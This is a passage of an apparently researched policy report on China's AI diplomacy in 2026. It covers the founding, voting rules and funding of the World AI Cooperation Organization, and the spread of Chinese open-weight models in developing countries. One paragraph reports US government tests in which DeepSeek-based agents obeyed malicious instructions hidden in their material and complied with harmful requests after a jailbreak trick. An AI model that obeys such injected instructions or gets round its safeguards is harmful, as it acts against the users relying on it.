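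On the same day, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which does not appear in any of the 13 points. Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The proposal did not win formal approval at the 2025 conference, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes.

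In June 2026 China released a white paper called "More Just and Equitable Global Governance", which presented AI as part of a wider campaign to change how international institutions work. In *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, Zhao (2026) reported that Wang Yi told the press conference China was speeding up the creation of WAICO. Zhao also reported that Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China supported the UN as the main channel. In Zhao's account, neither official explained how WAICO and the UN would fit together.

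### What Xi announced at WAIC

WAIC 2026 opened on 17 July, ten days after the Dialogue closed. Xi spoke there in person for the first time, according to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. The presidents and prime ministers on the programme came from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 "countries and international organizations" attended the conference. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) counts high-level representatives from about 80 at the governance meeting on the second day. The figure of 102 is a looser measure than the 163 delegations in Geneva because it mixes states with other bodies. The UN meeting therefore had the wider attendance, though Shanghai had the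 more senior Chinese speaker.

Much of Xi's speech would have been familiar to anyone who had listened to Li Lecheng and Jia Guide. He opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, asked for AI that stays under human control, and warned of "new historical injustice" if poor countries fell behind. His practical promises were newer. Besides the 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, he announced "international AI application cooperation centers" with six groupings, as listed in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026):

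- the African Union
- the Arab League
- ASEAN, the bloc of South-East Asian countries
- BRICS
- CELAC, which brings together Latin America and the Caribbean
- the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic bloc

The ministry's account gives no location, budget or opening date for any of the centres, only the five-year period that covers all three promises. The word "application" suggests that they will focus more on helping people use existing AI, in places such as farms and hospitals, than on research. If so, they could give people trained on Chinese courses somewhere to use their new skills after coming home, which many have lacked. But a single centre for the whole African Union would be too far away for most African trainees unless it had branches or did much of its work online.

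Offering help through six groupings saves Beijing from negotiating with each country separately, but it spreads the help unevenly. Egypt belongs to three of the groupings (the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS). The Pacific island states are not full members of any, and neither are Nepal and Bangladesh, which both asked in Geneva for a global AI fund.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other departments issued an action plan on the same day. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open-source development and digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The newspaper's summary contains no targets. The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. Including the NDRC, at least four parts of the Chinese government are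 now involved in AI capacity-building. As an economic planning agency, the NDRC is likely to see it partly as a way to develop markets, while the aid agency has more reason to ask what the recipients need.

China also issued a statement as chair of the conference, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair can usually publish such a statement without every participant's approval, so it is better evidence of Beijing's views than of a consensus among participants. It is more specific about safety than Li's speech in Geneva. China asked leading companies to develop models prudently and build in guardrails, called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and proposed a global emergency mechanism. It also warned that advanced AI could threaten power grids, banks, telecommunications and transport.

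Xi gave figures in Shanghai only eleven days after Li had given none in Geneva. Any host wants something to announce at its own event, so this need not have been a snub to the UN. But it meant the specific promises came at a meeting where China wrote the final statement, rather than one with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia.

### WAICO's members and ratifications

Xi told the conference that WAICO "has come into being". Representatives of 29 countries, including China, had signed the founding agreement the day before. The signing launched WAICO politically, but it did not yet exist legally, because a treaty of this kind takes effect only after enough signatories have ratified it.

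Besides China, the first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos sent deputy prime ministers or senior ministers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports that six of the 29 signatories belong to a communications body of post-Soviet states. The signatories include many of China's closest political partners, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, which are hard to dismiss as clients of Beijing.

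Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37, and by November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The known signatories do not include the United States or any EU country.

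Fewer governments have backed China's AI initiatives when doing so required a greater commitment. Resolution 78/311 had 143 sponsors, while WAICO, which is open to every state, has 38 signatories. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments can sponsor a resolution quickly but may need years to join an organisation. Still, more than a hundred governments that sponsored the Chinese resolution calling for capacity-building have not yet joined the Chinese organisation that is supposed to provide some of it.

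On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). At the same session, it removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. Li had spoken for China in Geneva four months earlier, and Xinhua gave no reason for the removal. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Russian state television's Vesti in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

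One more ratification would bring WAICO into legal existence, unless a country has already supplied it without publicity. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that China would keep working to make it a functioning body, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

### Its powers and money

Most of the details below come from Magliveras (2026), an article-by-article account of the agreement by a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

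| Subject | Provision in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Bodies | A Council, in which the members take decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting |
| Income | Members' dues, donations and revenue from projects |
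| Start | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal | Written notice of at least a year |

WAICO is mainly a coordinating body. It is meant to match supply with demand among its members, support capacity-building and open-source development, and align AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks it could one day produce binding rules without another treaty. That seems a long way off, because if there were no consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting would have to back rules that applied to themselves, and the organisation lists respect for sovereignty among its principles.

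Formally, China has one vote like every other member of WAICO, and Magliveras mentions no veto. But if WAICO starts with three members, any two will make a quorum and a two-thirds majority. If those three were China, Russia and one other country, China and Russia could adopt the budget and the rules of procedure over the third member's objections. Magliveras warns that a single vote could settle a matter, though that would happen only if the other member present abstained. He is right that the states that ratify first will have an outsized influence on how the organisation works, so the others have good reason to ratify quickly if they want a say.

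The danger shrinks as more countries join. If all 38 ratified, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China would then need many allies to win a contested vote, but it might rarely need to force one, because it is the host, the founder and the member with by far the most AI to share.

There are no published funding figures. WAICO's Council will set each member's dues using a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts its members into ten contribution classes, plus a lower one for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO chose this model. It lets poor countries join cheaply, but dues from mostly poor countries will not pay for many data centres, so the organisation will probably depend on China or on donors.

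Those donors may include companies and private individuals. The Council has to approve their gifts, which must not distort WAICO's aims. The agreement also allows the organisation to earn money from joint projects. One of WAICO's functions is to match supply with demand, so a Chinese AI company could give it money and then find customers through it. The Council would decide whether that counted as a distortion.

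Beijing's emphasis has changed since Ma described an organisation that would begin by writing guidelines. In November 2026 Guo said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The agreement still includes aligning rules and standards, but it makes sense to start with courses, which attract members and are easier to agree on. China might then offer future training places through WAICO. If members got priority, a government that wanted training would have a new reason to join. China has not announced any such plan, and Xi offered his 5,000 places to developing countries in general.

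### Can the UN be the main channel if China builds another?

WAICO is hard to reconcile with what Wang Yi said in 2024. He told the New York meeting that there was "only one system and one set of rules" in the world, with the UN at its core, and that a mechanism for global AI governance should be set up within the UN framework. Ten months later China proposed WAICO. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it "an independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But following the Charter, which every UN member has promised to do, does not make a body part of the UN.

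Beijing made its proposal a month before the General Assembly created the Dialogue and almost a year before the Dialogue first met, so it cannot have concluded from experience that the UN's new mechanism was too weak.

China says WAICO and the UN process will reinforce each other. The agreement provides some support for this, as it gives WAICO the task of promoting convergence with the UN process. In its statement as chair in Shanghai, China backed the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel by name. It was vaguer about how they would work together in practice, saying that WAICO would "maintain communication" with other international organisations and look for suitable forms of cooperation. That wording does not commit WAICO to reporting to the Dialogue, following the Panel's findings or sharing a budget.

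Jiang and Jiang offer a more careful defence. In their reading, "main channel" means that the UN connects the many existing schemes and aligns their norms, with the willing cooperation of everyone else. They say the term has never meant exclusive UN control over AI governance. On this view, WAICO no more contradicts the UN's role than does the AI work of the African Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

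Their article also gives good reasons for wanting something besides the UN. In 2025, 53 UN bodies reported 729 AI projects, and the two scholars complain of overlapping duties and poor coordination. Most of the UN's instruments on AI are voluntary, and because the UN works by consensus, it tends to avoid sensitive subjects. A smaller organisation such as WAICO, with its own staff and income, could run a training programme or a shared computing centre without waiting for 193 governments to agree, while the UN remained a forum for debate. Developing countries could benefit from that arrangement even if China's motives were entirely selfish.

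But the same article lists competition from other governance bodies among the obstacles to the UN's role. Jiang and Jiang were referring to other schemes, and criticise "small circles" drawn along ideological lines. A Chinese-led organisation with 38 members would still add to the competition. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, justifies WAICO partly on the grounds that AI governance is badly fragmented, and China made the same complaint in Shanghai. Creating another organisation is unlikely to reduce that fragmentation unless others close or merge into it.

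The overlap is greatest in technical standards. China's 2025 plan supported the role of the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, all established bodies that write such standards. WAICO is also meant to align technical standards among its members. It could address Qing Yuan's complaint about poor countries' absence by helping them prepare for negotiations at those bodies. But if WAICO wrote its own standards instead, Chinese products might be the first to meet them.

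A small government may have only a handful of people who understand AI policy, and they could soon have to prepare for the Dialogue in New York, WAICO's annual Council in Shanghai, a regional centre or two and the Group of Friends. That would leave them less time to write their own country's rules.

### What the UN and outside analysts made of it

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at WAIC the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That description is generous, since the initiative referred to a body within the UN framework. He also said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table.

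His presence was valuable to Beijing, and he evidently did not see WAICO as enough of a threat to boycott it. The rest of what he said fits the UN better than WAICO, because every nation already has a seat at the Dialogue. The Foreign Ministry's summary blends his speech with those of the Kazakh, Cambodian and Thai leaders, so all four appear to praise China's contribution and place their hopes in WAICO, and it is unclear how much of the praise was his. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was warmer. Xinhua quotes him as saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

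Magliveras doubts that WAICO will last if ratifications are slow, because members might then start to leave. He describes it as a project that one state has designed and, so far, carried out. He expects the EU to stay away because it has its own AI law, and believes the organisers are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America. He also cites an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who suggests that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions.

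His version of that argument is that the UN could hardly ignore WAICO if WAICO produced binding rules. In his view, the Dialogue would have to hear from it, and the Scientific Panel would draw on its work in drafting any legal instrument. The claim about the Dialogue is plausible, but the Panel would need a new mandate because the General Assembly has forbidden it to prescribe policies. WAICO members are more likely to gain influence by agreeing on a position in Shanghai and then repeating it in New York, much as the Group of Friends already does in Geneva. They could not carry the General Assembly with 38 votes, but they could make it hard to reach a "common understanding" they disliked.

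Magliveras is also critical of the UN, which he considers "in tatters", and thinks newcomers are bound to try to take over the role it has failed to fill. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, sees more ordinary motives. He told Nikkei Asia that Beijing uses WAIC to deliver its messages on what officials now call "AI diplomacy", and that it has a chance to look like the steadier partner while American export controls leave emerging countries unsure of their access to US models. Both explanations could be true, since a government can build an institution for the long term and benefit from the publicity in the meantime.

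For now, WAICO is too small and unfinished to displace the UN. China's preference will become clearer if it has to choose between them, for example when deciding where to send a draft standard or a large sum of money first. It made a similar choice on a small scale in July, when it chose Shanghai rather than Geneva for Xi's promises.

### Washington and Paris

China has also opened an AI dialogue with the United States that includes no developing countries. In September 2026 a reporter suggested to the Foreign Ministry that talks between two governments were closer to the American model of AI governance than to China's. The ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States at the same time, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*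 (2026). He called the bilateral talks important both for AI that benefits the world and for stable relations between the two countries.

In the remarks that Global Times quotes, Guo did not describe an agenda or answer the reporter's other question, whether such talks could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI. There are good reasons to hold the talks. The two countries have nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so any agreement on the most dangerous systems would have to include both. A meeting of 163 delegations is also a poor place to discuss a laboratory accident or an attack on a power grid.

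The talks are still hard to reconcile with China's complaints about "small-circle governance", since only two countries take part. Botswana has no seat at them but will have to live with whatever the two powers decide. Beijing could reduce the contradiction by reporting the results to the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

On 9 November, three days after China ratified the WAICO agreement, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not China. They promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

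China's absence proves little by itself. The United States, Google, Meta and the vast majority of governments did not sign either, and it is unclear whether the organisers asked China to join. China does not avoid Western hosts on principle. It took part in Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and in February 2025 it signed the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris, which the United States refused to sign.

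The content of the Call should not have been a great obstacle, since China's position paper of July 2026 had itself proposed global standards for testing large models. Its form fits Beijing's views less well. Companies signed alongside states, whereas China wants governments to lead, and six governments fall far short of the "broad international consensus" that Li Lecheng asked for in Geneva. Yet China accepted an even smaller group when it agreed to talk to Washington. Beijing seems to care less about how many countries take part than about whether it helps set the terms.

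## What part do Chinese AI models and companies play?

People in developing countries are far more likely to encounter Chinese AI through a free chatbot or a downloaded model than through a treaty or a training course. Companies make these models mostly to win customers, and Beijing presents them as a contribution to fairness. The models help countries that have the engineers and computers to use them. There is much less evidence about other Chinese systems used abroad, such as those for weather warnings and railway monitoring.

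### Why Li named DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek and Qwen were the easiest of Li Lecheng's offers in Geneva to check, because any delegate could download the models. They also required no new money from Beijing. If asked who would pay to share the benefits of AI, Li could point to companies that had already given their models away.

Chinese AI firms rely on open models, low costs and foreign markets because they have less capital than American firms, less access to advanced chips and smaller profits to share at home, according to Fortune (2026). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged that government support had also contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models, but warned that it might not last.

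Xi has given two reasons for wanting Chinese AI to spread. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In 2018 he had told the same body that leadership in AI has a "lead goose effect", according to The Wire China. The phrase suggests that the leading country sets the direction for the others, which is hard to reconcile with equality.

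Li called open-source AI an asset for all humanity while other Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign use of the country's most advanced models. Reuters reported this the day after the Dialogue closed, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. According to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, the commerce ministry had been discussing the limits for a month with Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, and the talks covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials had decided nothing, and any limits might apply only to future models.

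### How a free model saves money

Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. He adapted the model with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). He estimated that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

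With a closed model, Simons would pay the owner for every page the model reads. With an open-weight model, he would pay only for computers, electricity and staff, so he would save more as he processed more pages. A ministry with a few hundred documents a month might do better to pay per page, because a server with expensive chips costs nearly as much when idle as when busy.

The $1 million is Simons's own estimate, given to a Chinese state news agency, and he may have chosen an expensive way of using Claude. Even if his estimate was five times too high, the Chinese model would still have cost an eighth as much as Claude.

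Open weights can also help people who never download them, because any hosting company can run the same model and compete with others on price. The owner of a closed model can set its price alone.

Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI start-up, says most of his clients choose Chinese models because they cost less and need less computing power. He told Xinhua that this matters in Kenya because GPUs, the chips that run AI, are in short supply (*Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization*, 2026). His company works on local GPU infrastructure, so he benefits when clients run models in Kenya, but he would benefit equally if they ran an American open-weight model there.

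### What a free model leaves out

Kenya's technology minister told the Geneva plenary that his country needed affordable computing power, open and representative datasets, safe and accessible models, stronger skills, and fair financing (United Nations transcript). Of these, a free model supplies the model itself and slightly eases the shortage of computing power.

Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to an industry survey cited in Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026). More data centres would need a steady electricity supply. Chinese state-led investment in Africa is starting to tie data centres to energy projects, according to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation.

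The shortage of language data is different because money alone won't fix it quickly. Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology expert, told Xinhua that developers can retrain an open-weight model for a local language with a relatively small dataset. But someone still has to collect the text or speech, and speakers of the language have to check the model's output. Guatemala's representative similarly said in Geneva that inclusive AI cannot be limited to "expanding access to technologies designed in other contexts".

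Chinese technology companies helped Laos develop the first large language model for Lao in 2025, according to Yang's China Daily article *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (2026). Alex Gakuru, who heads a technology-law centre in Kenya, told Yang that the project was the best example of how the Global South could preserve its cultures in collaboration with China. Yang gives no test results, so it is unclear how well the model handles Lao.

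China's training is poorly matched to its offer of AI models. Adapting a model takes engineers, but most of the trainees on China's aid courses are officials, and three weeks of lectures in Wuhan would not enable them to retrain Qwen. The Fudan centre that helps run some of the courses seems to recognise the problem. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) says cooperation should go beyond "equipment procurement, platform access, or short-term training" to include local computing power, language models and tools for testing safety.

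### How many people use Chinese models?

Chinese models are popular with developers worldwide. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing open models, reported in the spring that they accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads in the past year. By August the site held 151,448 models adapted from Qwen, compared with 82,506 adapted from Google's models, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. These counts do not show how many people use the models, or where. One engineer can download a model a hundred times, and many adapted versions probably have no users.

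Company figures need more care. Alibaba said that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months and made over 300,000 derivatives (Rai, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026). That is twice as many derivatives as Hugging Face counted. In the same month, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cited a newspaper's figure of nearly a billion Qwen downloads in total. Alibaba may be counting downloads from other websites, but the Google and Meta figures in Rai's article come from Hugging Face, so the headline comparison is not like for like.

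The best figures on the use of Chinese models in developing countries come from Microsoft, which competes with the Chinese companies. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* reports that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which doesn't require a credit card, and to promotion by partners such as Huawei.

Few people in most African countries use any AI, so even a large market share for DeepSeek can mean few users. The table multiplies Microsoft's estimate of AI use by DeepSeek's market share. The shares come from EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, except the upper figure for Ethiopia, which comes from Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek*, a weaker source that also cites Microsoft.

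| Late 2025 | Working-age people using any AI | DeepSeek's share | Rough share of working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |
| Ethiopia | 6.8% | 11–18% | about 1% |

The last column is only a guide, because some people use more than one chatbot. The estimates of AI use are also rough. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company starts with data from its own products and adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much they use phones instead. The estimate depends mostly on this adjustment in countries where most people go online by phone. Microsoft's figures for Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania and five of their neighbours are all 6.8 per cent, up from 6.4 per cent six months before, so they look like one estimate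 for a whole region.

The method would also miss most of what Simons does, because Microsoft's data captures little of the use of models run on a server in Nairobi. Chinese AI may therefore matter more to African businesses than the chatbot figures suggest.

Free models have not yet narrowed the AI divide as Microsoft measures it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap grew from 10.6 percentage points in late 2025 to 12.1, though it might have been wider without DeepSeek.

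### Weather warnings, power lines and railways

Chinese officials and state media also point to finished systems that Chinese organisations have installed abroad. The best known is MAZU, the China Meteorological Administration's AI early-warning system for dangerous weather. Xi offered a weather-warning system to 30 countries in July. Xinhua lists Pakistan, Ethiopia, Mongolia and Djibouti among the countries that already have MAZU, and says it has reduced damage from extreme weather there.

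That would be a great benefit, but Xinhua doesn't name a storm that MAZU predicted or quote anyone from the four countries. Their weather services could show whether MAZU helps by publishing how many dangerous storms they predicted, how many hours' warning they gave and how often they raised false alarms, both before and after installing it. They would also need to show that the warnings reached the people at risk.

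The State Grid Corporation of China has installed its AI model, Bright Power, at its Brazilian subsidiary to help inspect power lines across rainforest and mountains. Brazilians may well get a safer grid, but a company using its own software transfers little technology to Brazil and doesn't show that a Brazilian buyer preferred the Chinese product.

The South African case is stronger on that point because the customer is the local railway authority. Huawei supplied a system that uses optical technology, cameras and AI to spot hazards on the line and send alerts. Xinhua says the system helps reduce safety incidents, but again gives no figure or comment from the railway.

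Li argues that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen make AI cheaper to adopt, but this may not apply to the three systems, because Xinhua doesn't describe any of them as open-weight. A weather service that receives MAZU may have to rely on China for repairs and updates.

The case of Uganda is better documented and less favorable to China. Developers there built Sunflower, a model for several languages, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work they used Google's open-weight Gemma, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. Developers can also train them for speech, which matters where many people can't read well. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than because they are Chinese.

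### What does China gain?

The evidence is strongest that Chinese companies gain customers by giving models away. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Alibaba gives Qwen away to draw people to its cloud business, where AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through that cloud to businesses in South-East Asia and Africa. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, but large hosting companies must negotiate a separate agreement to use it. Moonshot's income from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. These figures don't separate out income from developing countries, and Meinhardt and Nong doubt that every company giving away models has found a lasting way to profit from them.

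Huawei sells the hardware and cloud services needed to run free models. It has pledged over $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, Sharma writes. The combined total is 90 times Xi's 5,000 places, although much of the training may not be about AI. American companies run similar programmes. People who learn on one company's equipment are easier to sell to later, so corporate training probably does more for Chinese sales than a government seminar for diplomats.

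Chinese influence over technical standards is plausible but mostly still to come. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that the United States could lose the ability to set AI standards along with its lead in users. As early signs, Sharma notes that DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and that eight Chinese chipmakers could run its latest model the day it came out in spring 2026. But she adds that no model is a standard yet, because moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days.

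The weakest claim is that Chinese models win China support at the UN. Chatham House argues that Qwen's popularity reinforces China's bid to write AI rules through WAICO. Belarus, Cuba and Russia all signed the WAICO agreement and have very high DeepSeek shares in the table above, but influence from the models isn't needed to explain this. Their governments were close to Beijing long before DeepSeek existed, which would explain why they signed, and all three countries have restrictions on American AI services, which would explain the high shares. Stronger evidence would be a government without such ties that changed its UN votes after adopting Chinese models.

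The popularity of Chinese models in places like Nairobi gives the United States no obvious reason to relax its export controls, and so far it has led to threats of more restrictions. China could still gain if the controls mattered less. The USCC paper notes that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, and foreign buyers could help Chinese chipmakers grow.

In 2025 Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A similar project seems to have survived. Yao reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, now runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and calls Malaysia the first country in South-East Asia with a complete AI system of its own.

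### Do cheap models create dependence?

Sharma thinks they can, and compares them to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poor countries. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted a $1.5 billion offer, backed by Chinese state credit, from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it.

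Sharma accepts that suppliers lose control of a model once someone has downloaded it, but sees the danger in the next release. AI improves so fast that a model can look old within a year, and a country that has built its tools and trained its engineers around one family of models will want the new version.

Beijing has begun to regulate those new versions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and AI agents. The draft would give open-source releases an automatic licence and exempt chatbots and other online services. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to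 an account linked to state television.

This is milder than the July talks suggested, and developing countries can probably go on downloading Chinese models for now. But the exemption would make online services the easiest way to export Chinese AI, and they give foreign users the least control. A government can also stop issuing automatic licences. With such licences, China would be controlling exports, which it criticises the United States for doing, though less strictly so far.

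Defenders of Chinese models reply that American services create dependence too, and they had a recent example by the time of the Geneva meeting. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a security concern. According to Newsday, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users. About two weeks later it restored worldwide access to Fable 5, but offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Andrew Ng, an American AI researcher, told Noema (*China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*) that the episode had made many governments look at open-weight models, because nobody can take the weights back.

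Ng's argument is right about the weights a country already has, but it favours open models in general and applies equally to Google's Gemma. Uganda's developers could move from Qwen to Gemma because both were open, and Sharma notes that South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately mix Chinese and American bases. Dependence on Chinese models is shallow for now. Dependence is deeper for chips, data centres and cloud contracts because they cost far more to replace, and African projects that aim for independence often rely on American companies for their cloud.

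Training could add to the dependence, because the Chinese courses take officials to Chinese suppliers but show little sign of teaching them to compare products.

### Security and censored answers

The security risk depends on how people use a model. A clerk who types a citizen's medical details into DeepSeek's own chatbot sends them to a company in China, where the state could demand them. A ministry can avoid this by running the model on its own server. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, told China Daily (2026) that such control is the main advantage of Chinese open-weight models over many closed ones. Harun Katusya, a Kenyan data scientist, said in the same article that many African institutions are going digital without strong rules for AI. Clerks who have no rules to follow will probably use the free chatbot.

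Running a model locally does not make it resistant to manipulation. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre belongs to a government that wants to sell American AI, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But the differences are large. A ministry that lets an AI agent read its email should run such a test on any model it plans to use.

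Deliberate sabotage is harder to prove. Sharma notes that after years of suspicion there is still no publicly confirmed case of a state using a back door in Huawei equipment to spy. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hidden flaw in an AI model would be hard to find even with access to its weights.

Censorship is easier to observe. The same American tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Developers can train a model to answer differently, but they have to notice the problem first. A team building a farming assistant, for example, has little reason to ask the model about Tiananmen Square.

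Sunflower's answers suggest that local retraining can introduce its own bias. Two of its three answers on whether Chinese competition hurts Ugandan businesses described how local firms could benefit, and the other acknowledged that they had to work harder to survive. Its answers also played down corruption in Ugandan politics, including the law that lets members of parliament set their own salaries, which Qwen's answers cover freely. This softness must therefore have come from a source other than Qwen, perhaps the Ugandan texts the developers used. Three answers prove little about China, but the answers on corruption show that local control of a model doesn't guarantee frank answers about the local government.

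### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means asking a strong model many questions and training another model on its answers. If the accusation is true, American companies paid for part of the cost saving that Li credited to Chinese open-source models.

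Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself. But their defense doesn't address permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

It is also unclear how much distillation helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its version, and only the companies' training records could settle the question.

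The dispute matters to developing countries mainly because Washington might restrict Chinese AI. Sharma writes that by September it was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. China's commerce ministry firmly opposes sanctions on the country's AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

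A developer in Nairobi could keep using any version of Qwen already on her own server. But a decision in Washington or Beijing could stop her getting the next one, because Qwen is developed in China and she probably downloaded it from Hugging Face, which is based in New York.

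## How did other governments respond, and who else offers help?

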